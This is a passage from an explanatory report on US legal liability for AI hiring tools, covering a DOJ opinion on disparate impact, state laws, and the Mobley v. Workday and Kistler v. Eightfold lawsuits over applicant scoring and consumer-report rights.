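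The opinion has changed federal enforcement more than employers' liability. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still lose cases under Title VII. Mills reports that fourteen state attorneys general resisted the opinion in September 2026, issuing joint guidance that disparate-impact claims are lawful and enforceable under their own statutes. According to Clark Hill, New Jersey's rules expressly cover automated decision tools. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI with a discriminatory effect on employment decisions.

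Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion can complicate the decision whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Stopping would be a mistake for an employer that recruits in several states, because it would still be liable in those states and would know less about its tool. But the opinion treats a neutral change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It is safer to drop the career-gap deduction because it doesn't help identify good payroll clerks, and to record that reason. Adjusting scores until the groups match would be much riskier.

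### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US case is against a provider, the software company Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that every employer rejected him. Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' claim that the tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, disabled people and people over 40, partly because Workday trains them on data about employers' existing staff. Workday disputes this, saying that the tools assess only job qualifications and that its customers control who gets rejected.

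The case involves three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Published accounts of the rulings and filings don't say whether any of these features uses a language model, but the question of who is liable would be much the same either way.

The court's rulings so far have decided which claims can continue. It has not found that the tools discriminate. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Livermore Vine (2024) reports her warning that Workday's position would let companies "escape liability for hiring decisions" by handing those decisions to someone else or to AI. She rejected the claims that Workday intended to discriminate.

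On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law to continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she held an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software penalises signs of illness, such as medical leave. HR Dive reports that this plaintiff has asthma and has survived cancer. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants that the plaintiffs had added without permission.

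The court has not finally decided whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, it provisionally let people aged 40 or over join a collective age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this step is low. More than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify wider classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

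Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case, and that each customer decides which features to switch on. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

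These are serious obstacles for the plaintiffs, but missing age data doesn't show that age had no effect. Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that didn't. But most applications don't lead to an offer. Workday's software handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, about one offer for every 13 applications, so similar accounts from applicants to both sets of employers are weak evidence about the tools. Comparing groups' selection rates with and without a feature would be much stronger evidence.

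The case has also shown how hard it can be to get evidence from a provider. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-test data confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday didn't lose this protection by publishing a fact sheet that mentioned the tests. The judge also found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controls its customers' applicant data, though some customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday.

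An employer can't avoid liability by blaming its provider. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites lawyers who expect employers to answer for their providers' mistakes, and Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars the use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. A contract can settle who pays, but it doesn't remove the employer's duty to applicants. Under its contract, the invented employer should receive the results of the provider's bias tests and a log of which applications the tool scored and with what settings.

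### Kistler v. Eightfold and the right to dispute a report

A second case concerns whether applicants can see and correct what a tool produces about them. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, the maker of Match Score, in a California court. They claim its applicant scores and profiles are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that also covers background checks for employers. The case later moved to federal court.

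The plaintiffs suing Eightfold AI don't have to prove discrimination to win. Their complaint alleges that Eightfold gathers data from online sources, including social media, and gives applicants no chance to correct errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert" before anyone reads their applications.

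In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it supplies software that employers use internally to analyse information from applicants, and is not a consumer reporting agency. Much may depend on where the data comes from, since a tool that scores only the résumé an applicant submitted looks less like a background check than one that adds facts from social media. In October, Mills still described the question as open.

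The plaintiffs' theory doesn't depend on the technology, so it could also apply to suitability reports that a language model writes, even though Eightfold contrasts Match Score with general-purpose language models.

If a tool's output is a consumer report, the employer needs the applicant's permission to obtain it. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant can then dispute an error, perhaps before the employer fills the job, and the agency that produced the report must investigate, usually within 30 days.

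This could let the hypothetical payroll applicant discover that the parser had recorded three years of payroll work as one. But rejected applicants have no suitability report to read, and a copy of their score, such as 64, would not reveal the missing years, so they would also need to see the data used to calculate it.

In the EU and the UK, people can already ask for a copy of their personal data and have mistakes corrected. The EU's top court ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and a suitability report seems similar. But applicants usually have to ask, and few would think to ask for a document they don't know exists.

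A right to dispute a report works best against errors that hurt the person it describes. If the tool wrongly credits an applicant with a payroll certificate, that applicant has little reason to dispute the report before the interview. Another applicant who lost the interview slot as a result can't dispute it, because the error is in someone else's report.
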